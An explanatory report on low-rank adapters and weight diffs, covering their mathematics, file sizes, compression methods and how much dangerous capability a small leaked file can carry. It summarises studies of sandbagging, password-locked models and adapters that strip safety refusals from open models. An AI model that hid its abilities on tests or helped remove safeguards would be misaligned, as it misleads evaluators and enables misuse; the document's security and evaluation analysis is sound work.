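# Low-rank adapters and weight diffs as small, easily leaked files that can make an AI model dangerous

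## What are low-rank adapters and weight diffs, and why does capability testing produce them?

A low-rank adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large AI model behaves. A weight diff does the same job by recording how each number in a modified model differs from the original. Companies, researchers and hobbyists make such files to give a general model a house style, a new language or a specialist skill. Safety testers sometimes train a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon so they can measure how much help it could give. The resulting file can be far smaller than the model and far easier to copy. Whether it needs the same protection as the model depends first on what it contains.

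### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers arrange them in rectangular grids called matrices, and the model multiplies its input by these matrices, layer after layer. The leading models now have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Training sets the weights' values, first in a long run over an enormous body of text and then in shorter rounds on narrower material.

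Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task or behaviour. The base model is the model that fine-tuning starts from, even if it was already a chat assistant.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. With a closed-weight model, only the developer and its partners hold the weights, and everyone else sends requests to their servers. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once people have downloaded copies.

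The difference matters for safety because much of the protection around a closed model is outside its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of closed models rely on content classifiers and usage rules as well as training. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can switch off the classifiers and ignore the rules. That leaves only whatever restraint the developer trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can change that too.

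### The full diff and the adapter

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight diff, or delta:

Δ = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

Anyone who has the base model and Δ can add them to get the exact fine-tuned model. But Δ has one entry for every entry in the base model, so without compression it takes up about as much space as the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the Microsoft paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, lists among the main drawbacks of full fine-tuning that each new task produces another model-sized set of numbers.

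Their way round it began with a hypothesis. Earlier work had suggested that large models can learn new tasks through far fewer degrees of freedom than they have weights. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model undergoes in fine-tuning is similarly simple, and that the product of two thin matrices could therefore stand in for Δ. They froze the base weights and trained only the thin matrices. In the notation now common, a weight matrix W becomes

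W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The rank r, which is the inner dimension that B and A share, sets the size of the adapter and limits how complicated a change it can express. The constant α scales the product, and dividing α by r keeps the strength of the change roughly steady when an engineer tries a different rank. An adapter is the collection of these A and B pairs, one for each weight matrix the engineer chose to adapt.

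A three-by-three example shows how little it takes to change a whole matrix. Let r = 1 and α = 1, let B be the column (1, 2, −1), and let A be the row (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Each entry of BA is one number from B times one number from A:

```
     W                  BA                     W'
 2   0   1        0.1   0.2   0.3        2.1   0.2   1.3
 1   3   0   +    0.2   0.4   0.6   =    1.2   3.4   0.6
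 0   1   2       -0.1  -0.2  -0.3       -0.1   0.8   1.7
```

Six stored numbers have changed all nine entries. That is only three fewer numbers than the full matrix, but the difference grows quickly with the size of the matrix. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while a rank-1 pair for it has 2,000.

The low rank that keeps an adapter small also restricts the changes it can make. In the example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). A reduces each input to a single number, which measures how closely the input matches one pattern, and B uses that number to scale one fixed direction of change in the output. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pattern-and-response pairs for each matrix. A higher rank loosens the restriction, and Hu and colleagues note that adapting every matrix at its full rank would allow roughly the same changes as full fine-tuning.

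Hu and colleagues filled A with random values and B with zeros, so that BA was zero and the adapted model behaved like its base until the first training update. They adapted only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates words to one another. Thinking Machines Lab later got clearly better results by adapting all the layers. Engineers now treat the choice of layers and the rank as main settings, so two LoRAs of the same model can be quite different. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a study of small open models, varied the rank (16 or 64), the matrices adapted (a few or all), the training data and the safety test, and found widely different effects on safety and skill.

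An engineer can use a finished adapter in two ways. The first is to load it beside the base model, so that the software computes the base's output and the adapter's contribution separately and adds them. The second is to add (α/r)BA to the base's weights once and save the result as a merged model, which is as large as the base and runs just as fast. Subtracting (α/r)BA from the merged weights restores the base, and the engineer can then add a different adapter.

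An adapter is low-rank because its maker trained it that way, not because someone compressed a full diff. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights that the two training methods produce and found that their internal structure differs markedly. A full diff isn't guaranteed to be low-rank, so anyone who wants a small file from it has to compress it after training and accept whatever the compression loses.

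### Why testers fine-tune

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Prompting takes the least effort, but it often fails to show all that the model can do. The model may refuse the question, or it may do a task badly under every prompt the tester tries, even though it is capable of doing it well. In both cases, the test score understates what someone with the weights could get the model to do.

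In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, in some cases even when each subject had its own password.

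The method can fail to bring out a hidden ability, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks it. When the demonstrations were poor, the models performed well below their hidden ability no matter how many examples the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's correct attempts, needed no demonstrations, but it stalled when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer. A password is also an artificial lock, and a capability hidden for some other reason may be harder to reach.

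*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later applied this idea to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A team of auditors had to work out which models were hiding their ability. Once the rules allowed training, the auditors fine-tuned on a single example of the task, which turned their earlier guess about one model into a confident and correct verdict. The training also produced some ordinary improvement, and on one evaluation the resulting rise in a model's score kept the team suspicious of it. A gain after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model already had the skill or that the training supplied some of it.

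The ambiguity matters less if the concern is theft. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can also fine-tune it, and won't care whether the skill was already in the model or added by fine-tuning. Testers who want to measure the worst case therefore have to do more than prompt the model.

Testers can train a model to refuse less or to become more skilled. A model that already knows the answer but declines to give it only needs to change when it complies. Raising skill takes practice on the tasks of the field, and usually good data, tools and a way to grade the results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) made this distinction in testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose original version scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer. Either kind of training produces an elicited variant, but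 a file that raises skill is worth more to a thief because it may contain the results of training with expert data and a large computing budget. A file that only reduces refusals saves the thief a fairly routine job.

In practice, removing refusals and training for skill can overlap. *Ablating Safety* (2026) compared several ways of making open-weight models more useful for authorised security work. An edit aimed only at refusals did not reliably recover competence, and a random edit sometimes worked just as well. Adapters did better, and those trained only on the security task removed the security refusals in all three models tested, as did the adapters aimed at refusals. Both kinds of adapter passed half of a set of repair tasks, compared with a quarter for the unmodified models, but there were only four tasks, so the difference proves little. The study suggests that training for skill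 can also remove refusals, and that a model that refuses less is not necessarily more skilled.

### Does elicitation leave adapters behind?

Adapters are the usual choice outside the large laboratories. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) calls them the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned language models and estimates that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters.

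Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the training software must store continually updated statistics for every weight it adjusts. An adapter leaves nearly all the weights frozen, and frozen weights don't need these statistics. Using adapters on GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and trained about 25 per cent faster. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes ten times as many chips as running the same model, while adapter training needs only slightly more than running it. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the lab's results, puts the computation for adapter training at about 67 per cent of that for full fine-tuning.

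Adapters also suit anyone who needs many variants at once. One server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters in memory, and answer requests to all of them at the same time. A testing team could keep a cyber variant, a biology variant and a variant that refuses less on the same machines. Thinking Machines Lab lists quick transfer between machines as another advantage of adapters, though the same property is the main security concern.

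The main objection to adapters used to be that they might perform worse than full fine-tuning, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) still treated this as an open question. Thinking Machines Lab has since found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at very low rank, but fall behind when the training data exceeds the adapter's capacity. Even a few hundred demonstrations are far too few to reach that limit.

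A testing team therefore has good reasons to use adapters, but it is harder to establish whether testing teams do use them, and the published cases differ. *Ablating Safety* trained adapters. So did Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish in their 2023 work on undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Greenblatt and colleagues cite as a forerunner. *Follow the Norm* (2026) used adapters to override the safety training of open models that handle both images and text. It studies behaviour more than dangerous skill, but its authors withheld the adapters because of the risk of misuse, while conceding that the technique is widely available. Greenblatt and colleagues, however, updated all the weights, which was feasible because their models were small and a memory-saving training method let each run fit on a single chip.

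The developers of the largest models disclose less. Wallace and colleagues say they share only high-level details to avoid instructing attackers. For the biology training, they name the data, the tools and OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, but don't say whether the run changed every weight or trained an adapter. They did not release the resulting weights in any form. Even this much disclosure is unusual, since Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that misuse assessments in general are often opaque about how they were carried out, but grants that some opacity may be prudent because details can help attackers.

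These cases are too few to show how often elicitation leaves adapters behind. The evidence that it does is good for academic and other small teams. For frontier developers, it is plausible but unconfirmed. Adapters save more memory on bigger models, but a company that already has a training cluster and software built to update a whole model has less need to save memory than anyone else.

A developer that fine-tuned every weight has no adapter, but it does have the base model and the version fine-tuned for capability testing. Anyone who can read both can subtract one from the other and compress the difference, so whether the developer trained an adapter matters less than one might expect.

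## How small are these files?

An adapter's size follows from the shapes of its A and B matrices. For a weight matrix that turns d_in input numbers into d_out output numbers, and therefore holds d_in × d_out weights, the count is

numbers in the pair = r(d_in + d_out)

The matrix grows with the product of its two dimensions, while the pair grows only with their sum.

Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, contains many 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, each with 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 pair of adapter matrices for one of them holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. Doubling the rank doubles the pair's size, and at rank 2,048 the pair would be as large as the original matrix.

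### From one matrix to a whole model

Thinking Machines Lab added up r(d_in + d_out) over all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model with about 8 billion parameters. The total was about 3 million numbers at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, a rank-1 adapter takes about 6 megabytes, a rank-16 adapter roughly 88 megabytes, and a rank-256 adapter 1.4 gigabytes. The base model takes 16 gigabytes in the same format. Saving an adapter at 32 bits doubles its size.

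File size is a poor guide to what an adapter has learned. In the lab's tests, a rank-128 adapter on this model's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, learned better than a rank-256 adapter on its attention matrices. The two adapters are almost the same size, with 0.24 billion and 0.25 billion numbers respectively.

The adapters people share tend towards the lower end of this range. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, randomly sampled 1,742 model repositories from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. The 388 adapter repositories averaged about 52 megabytes each (20.09 gigabytes in total), while the rest averaged about 15 gigabytes. Adapters made up 22 per cent of the repositories but 0.1 per cent of the data. Updates can be much smaller, down to 26 bytes in one experiment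 on school mathematics.

The best-known size figure dates from 2021, when Hu and colleagues reported that low-rank adaptation cut the storage needed for each version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. The formula gives nearly the same size. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and they adapted two attention matrices per layer at rank 4. That makes 96 × 2 × 4 × 24,576, or about 19 million numbers, which take up about 38 megabytes at two bytes each. The reduction was so large largely because they adapted so little of the model. A rank-16 adapter on every matrix in those layers would take about 680 megabytes, which is still only about a five-hundredth of the model's size.

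### When an adapter is not small

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and the model sends each word to only a few of them. Every expert has its own weight matrices. When Thinking Machines Lab tested such a model, it trained a separate adapter on each expert, so the number of matrix pairs rose with the number of experts.

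Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Its published configuration has 60 mixture-of-experts layers with 384 routed experts in each. An expert consists of three matrices that connect a width of 7,168 to a width of 2,048. The formula gives:

- 7,168 + 2,048 = 9,216 numbers per matrix at rank 1
- 9,216 × 3 × 384 × 60 ≈ 637 million numbers for all the experts at rank 1
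- 637 million × 16 ≈ 10.2 billion numbers at rank 16, or about 20 gigabytes

This adapter is larger than Llama-3.1-8B itself, although it is only about 1 per cent of the 2 terabytes that Kimi K2 would take at 16 bits. Thinking Machines Lab used a smaller design, dividing the rank by the number of experts active at one time. That number is eight in both the lab's test model and Kimi K2, so a nominal rank of 16 becomes rank 2 for each expert, and the file shrinks to about 2.5 gigabytes. An adapter on the attention matrices alone would take on the order of 100 megabytes, though the lab found that such adapters learn less well, including on mixture-of-experts models. The size of a LoRA for a trillion-parameter model can therefore range from about 100 megabytes to 20 gigabytes, depending on its rank and which matrices it adapts.

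### Compressing a diff without loss

A full diff starts out as large as the model but compresses much better, because fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with their base and found that the differences formed a narrow bell curve around zero. A diff against the wrong base loses this advantage. The differences were much larger and less structured when they compared Mistral models with the Llama base, even though the two families have nearly the same architecture.

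The safest method keeps every bit. Wang and colleagues built it into a storage system called zLLM, or ZipLLM. For each weight, the software lines up the 16 bits of the base value with the 16 bits of the fine-tuned value. It writes a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ:

```
base          0  01111011  1001100
fine-tuned    0  01111011  1001011
difference    0  00000000  0000111
```

In each 16-bit model weight, the first bit gives the sign, the next eight give the rough magnitude and the last seven give the finer detail. Fine-tuning almost never flips the sign and mostly changes the finer detail, so the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base contains many zeros, and an ordinary compression program can make it much smaller. Applying the difference to the base restores the fine-tuned model exactly.

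Many models shrank by more than half, at about 1.4 gigabytes per second on a rented server. The complete system, which also removes duplicate files and matrices, cut storage for the whole sample by 49.5 per cent. Such savings matter to a company that hosts petabytes of models, but a file half the size of a model is still large. The last few bits of each weight change almost randomly, and no lossless method can compress random bits much, so making a small file requires giving up some accuracy.

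### One bit per weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the direction in which each weight had moved. Their method replaces each entry of the diff with +1 or −1 and stores one scale, α, for the whole matrix. The starting value of α is the average size of the entries, ignoring their signs. For a small diff, where α is 0.02, this gives:

```
       Δ                signs           α × signs
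 0.03   -0.01         +1   -1         0.02   -0.02
-0.02    0.02         -1   +1        -0.02    0.02
```

Each sign takes one bit, instead of the sixteen needed for the full number. The software then runs a small amount of ordinary web text through both the compressed and the original fine-tuned model, and adjusts the scales until the outputs match as closely as possible. Because there is only one number to adjust per matrix, this takes about ten minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model on six data-centre chips.

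The compression falls short of sixteenfold because Liu and colleagues did not compress the layers that convert words to numbers and back. Those layers make up a smaller share of larger models, so the compression ratio improves with model size. They report that the diff for Llama 2-7B shrank from 13.48 to 1.24 gigabytes, and the one for Llama 2-70B from 137.95 to 8.95.

Liu and colleagues measured how much quality the chat versions of these models lost. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7B model fell from 22.7 to 20.2 per cent, while the 70B model rose from 47.6 to 48.8. On MT-Bench, which scores longer conversations out of ten, both lost less than 0.1 points. Adjusting the scales mattered more for the larger model. Without it, the 70B model's truthfulness score dropped from 52.8 to 41.6 per cent, below that of the untouched base. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading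 much into tests that the base already does well on, since a good score there may not come from the diff.

The loss was larger in some later tests. When *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) applied BitDelta to three 7B models fine-tuned for mathematics, code and chat, their average score fell from 45.4 to 41.9. In *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested BitDelta without the adjustment step on four newer models, including one from the Llama 3.1 family, and the average score fell only from 57.4 to 57.1.

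Huang and colleagues' own method cuts each matrix of differences into square patches and applies the mathematical transform that JPEG uses to compress photographs. It stores the half of the patches with the largest changes at two bits per number and stores nothing for the rest, for an average of one bit per number, plus a little extra to record each patch's range of values. The average score was 57.6 or 57.7, depending on patch size, so the compression did not measurably lower it. The method needs no training and no sample text.

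### Throwing most of the diff away

One bit per weight is the floor for a method that stores something about every weight. Going lower means deleting entries, which engineers call pruning. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* combines pruning with coarse rounding in a method named UltraDelta:

1. It rounds each entry of the diff to one of sixteen levels, which takes four bits instead of sixteen.
2. It deletes 95 per cent of the entries at random, spread evenly across the sixteen levels. Layers whose entries vary more keep a larger share.
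3. It multiplies the surviving entries by up to 20 to make up for those it deleted.

Keeping one entry in twenty at a quarter of the precision gives 20 × 4 = 80, which matches the 80-fold compression the paper reports for the 7B models. For the 13B models, deleting 97 per cent of entries gave a reported ratio of 133. The compressed models scored slightly higher on average than the originals, 45.6 against 45.4 at 7B and 52.1 against 50.9 at 13B. The suggested explanation is that pruning reduces overfitting, where a model has learned its training examples too closely. However, the 7B mathematics model's score fell from 41.6 to 38.8 per cent.

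The larger problem is that the factor of 80 counts only the surviving values, not their positions, which software also needs to rebuild the diff. An efficient list of positions would take about 0.29 bits per original entry, on top of 0.2 bits for the values. Including both lowers the ratio to about 33, which is still twice the compression of one bit per weight.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeltaDQ*, reported the most striking numbers, and the same question affects them more. Their method divides each row of the diff into groups and deletes a fixed share of every group at random. It rounds the remaining entries to four bits and sorts them by value into separate matrices. With eight matrices, each covers only two of the sixteen possible values, so one bit per entry can distinguish them. Jiang and colleagues count that one bit and report 128-fold compression for WizardMath-7B, a mathematics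 model, whose accuracy fell from 55.5 to 52.7 per cent. For the 70B version, they report 512-fold compression and a fall from 81.8 to 79.9 per cent.

Sorting doesn't remove any information, because the other three bits are now implied by which matrix an entry is in, and the file has to record that too. Jiang and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since the 7B model has exactly the same accuracy at 32-fold, 64-fold and 128-fold compression. With sixteen matrices, every entry in a matrix has the same value, so the values need almost no storage and the ratio becomes meaningless. If all four bits and an efficient list of positions are counted, the real ratios are about 15 for the 7B model and 49 for the 70B. Software that could regenerate the random deletions from a short stored number would not need the list, but the ratios would then be 32 and 128, a quarter of those reported.

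Even on the stricter count, the diff of a 70B model is about 3 gigabytes instead of 138. Jiang and colleagues found that larger models tend to be easier to compress, which suggests that frontier models might compress at least as well. But none of the models in these four compression studies had more than 70 billion parameters, and the results vary with the model and its training. UltraDelta reached a ratio of 800 on a small language model but only 40 on a model that handles both images and text. That model's accuracy at answering questions about pictures fell from 83.5 to 75.7 per cent.

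### Turning a full fine-tune into an adapter

Someone who has a full diff might prefer an ordinary adapter, because it is smaller still and common software can load it. The standard way to make one is a singular value decomposition. This technique rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, and sorts them from the most important to the least:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

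Here each u is a column, each vᵀ is a row, and each σ measures how much its piece contributes. Keeping only the first r pieces gives the closest rank-r approximation of the diff. The remaining columns form B and the remaining rows form A, with the σ values split between them.

This works best when the σ values shrink quickly. If the first sixteen pieces account for nearly all of the change, a rank-16 adapter will behave almost like the full fine-tune. Liu and colleagues examined a 4,096 by 4,096 diff from a fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B and found that the change was spread over many pieces. This fits Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning and adapter training leave different structures in the weights.

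They then extracted adapters from Llama 2-7B Chat and tested them:

| Version | Approximate size of change file | GSM8K (per cent) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no change | none | 13.6 | not tested |
| Full fine-tune | 13.5 GB | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| BitDelta | 1.24 GB | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Extracted adapter, rank 128 | 0.64 GB | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Extracted adapter, rank 16 | 0.08 GB | 7.1 | 4.73 |

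The rank-16 adapter made the base model worse at mathematics. The rank-128 adapter recovered less than half of the full model's improvement. Liu and colleagues also trained the extracted adapters further to match the full model's outputs. This raised their MT-Bench scores slightly but lowered their mathematics scores to 11.8 and 5.1 per cent.

This result covers only one model and two ranks, so it doesn't rule out extraction in general. General chat training also changes many behaviours at once, and a diff from narrower training might be simpler. The decomposition works better when it keeps many pieces at low precision. Delta-CoMe does this, using more bits for the important pieces and fewer for the rest. In the tests in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling*, it did slightly better than BitDelta at the same sixteenfold compression. But the result is a compressed diff of about a gigabyte rather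 than a small adapter.

If a developer fine-tuned every weight, the compressed diff is therefore the more realistic leak. It would be perhaps a fifteenth to a fiftieth of the model's size, while an adapter trained as one from the start can be a hundredth or less.

### What fits where

Common email services limit attachments to about 25 megabytes, so only the smallest adapters can be sent that way. An ordinary USB stick holds 64 to 256 gigabytes, enough for anything short of a very large model, and a pocket-sized portable drive holds several terabytes, enough for even a trillion-parameter model. Small size matters most when someone has to send the file over a network, where a cap on outgoing data could delay a 2-terabyte copy without noticeably slowing an 88-megabyte one.

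The rows for Kimi K2 are calculations from its configuration. Its one-bit diff assumes that the results from smaller models carry over.

| File | Size | Smallest common carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | 6 MB | Email attachment |
| GPT-3 adapter, two attention matrices per layer, rank 4 | 35 MB | USB stick |
| Rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | 88 MB | USB stick |
| Pruned and rounded diff of a 7B model, with positions | about 0.4 GB | USB stick |
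| One-bit diff of Llama 2-7B | 1.24 GB | USB stick |
| Rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 GB | USB stick |
| One-bit diff of Llama 2-70B | 8.95 GB | USB stick |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, or an uncompressed diff of it | 16 GB | USB stick |
| Rank-16 adapter on every expert of Kimi K2 | about 20 GB | USB stick |
| One-bit diff of Kimi K2 | about 125 GB | Large USB stick |
| Kimi K2 at 16 bits, or an uncompressed diff of it | about 2 TB | Portable drive or disk array |

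## How much dangerous capability can a small file carry?

The size of a file sets an upper limit on how much information fine-tuning could have put into it, and the useful content is often far smaller. Fine-tuning can do three things to a model, and they need very different amounts of information. It can make a model that used to refuse requests comply with them, which should take little information because the model can already do both. It can bring out a skill that the base model has but uses unreliably. It can also add knowledge that the base model lacks, such as an unpublished laboratory result, which takes at least as much space as the shortest way of writing it down.

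### Telling a hidden skill from a new one

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has learned in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of p needs −log₂(p) bits to record that answer. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/16 costs 4. As training makes its first pass through the data, the software adds up the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. It then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

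EDL = (total cost of the n training answers) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose five training answers take 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and each new answer takes 1 bit with the finished model. The excess description length (EDL) is the 9 bits for the training answers minus 5 bits for five new ones, or 4 bits. If the training answers are random, the EDL is near zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

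Donoway and colleagues work with proofs and toy models, while *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example unlocked much of the model's best performance. The measure is limited for safety work because it averages over all the questions, so something the model learns about a rare question adds little to the total, even if that question is the dangerous one.

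*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of weights closed 95 per cent of the gap. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the same idea to test for hidden behaviours. The test trains a random fraction of a model's weights for 100 steps and compares how much of a behaviour appears with how much appears when all the weights are trained. If the behaviour appears after training far fewer weights than similar control models need, the model probably had it already.

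The smallest useful file may be a short program rather than an adapter. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that would bring an existing model to a given score. They counted the script and any data or adapter inside it towards its length, but not the model or standard software libraries. Their pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent.

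The shortest programs mostly contained a compressed prompt, the mid-length ones contained compressed training examples, and only the longest contained an adapter. Guarding a very small adapter may therefore achieve little if a well-written prompt can do the same job. The training data can also be a smaller file to steal than a weight diff. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, while a one-bit diff of their smallest model, with 3 billion weights, would take about 375 megabytes. Anyone with the base model, the data and enough computing power could train the model again.

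The last few points of performance can require a much longer program. SmolLM3, the smallest model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the model's own size, to reach its best GSM8K score, while Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes. After these models had gone through post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, perhaps partly because post-training had already included the training data for these tests. All these lengths are upper limits, because no one can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

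### One bit per attempt

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model writes an attempt, a grader marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt, called an episode, supplies only about one bit of information, however long it is. The model wrote the text itself, so only the mark is new information.

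In supervised training, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce someone else's answer, so every token (a word or part of a word) can add information. The lab estimates that a token typically adds about one bit. That is the amount needed to memorise the text, and probably more than the model needs to learn the general lesson.

The argument can be made more exact. In the basic algorithm, each episode changes the weights by

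G = S × A

where S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely and A, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than average. S depends on the model and its own text, and the grader has no influence on it. The update therefore can't contain more information about what the grader rewards than A does. If A can take B different values, that is at most log₂(B) bits, or one bit when there are only two.

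A right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each mark supplies about 0.08 bits on average. If every attempt fails, the marks supply nothing, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stalled on locked models that almost never got an answer right.

The lab trained on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt provides at most one bit of information, so the total is at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B holds about 3 million numbers, nearly ten for every bit. The same calculation gives less than 0.7 megabytes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained over 5.3 million episodes. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that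 training, but it did not test this.

To test the argument, the lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning. It chose a Llama model because the Qwen models had seen pretraining data that improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what the new training added. For each method, the lab tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and compared the best results. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise in the results.

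A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave the same pattern. Adapters of different sizes and the fully fine-tuned model improved at almost the same rate, including on competition mathematics problems that were not in the training set. Both methods also produced models that reviewed and corrected their own work. The lab cautions that the one-bit figure may apply only to this family of algorithms, because others could extract more information from each episode. *Tina*, a separate project, used adapters and reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than 20 per cent.

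An adapter trained with reinforcement learning can hold a few hundred kilobytes of information that took a great deal of computing to find. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage for each token of its training data. A reinforcement-learning episode, by contrast, may run to thousands of tokens and yield at most one bit.

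### Reasoning from 26 bytes

If 320,000 bits are more than enough, even a rank-1 adapter is much larger than it needs to be. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how far it could shrink. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

1. The software takes a singular value decomposition of the base model's own matrix W and keeps the two most important pieces. These give U, Σ and Vᵀ.
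2. It generates a set of small random matrices, P₁ to Pᵤ, which stay fixed.
3. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each random matrix goes into the mix.
4. Many weight matrices can share the same v values, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single number.

Training produces only the v values. A recipient can recompute U, Σ and Vᵀ from the base model, but also needs the code and either the same random matrices or the seed used to generate them.

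For their best-known result, Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning on GSM8K to train a 13-number adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up 26 bytes, or 52 characters when written out. An ordinary rank-1 adapter for the same model has about 2.5 million numbers, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reran TinyLoRA at sizes from one number upwards. The GSM8K training set has 7,500 problems, and the team made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The adapter could store only 208 bits of what those episodes supplied.

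The adapted model scored 91 per cent, but the adapter's contribution is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The score is 76 per cent in the text but 88.2 per cent in the main results table, which lists 76.0 per cent for the smaller 3B version. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about 3.

Training on harder problems gave a clearer result. These are the same model's average scores on six mathematics tests:

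| Numbers trained | Size at 16 bits | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.3 |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1 |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 gigabytes | 55.2 |

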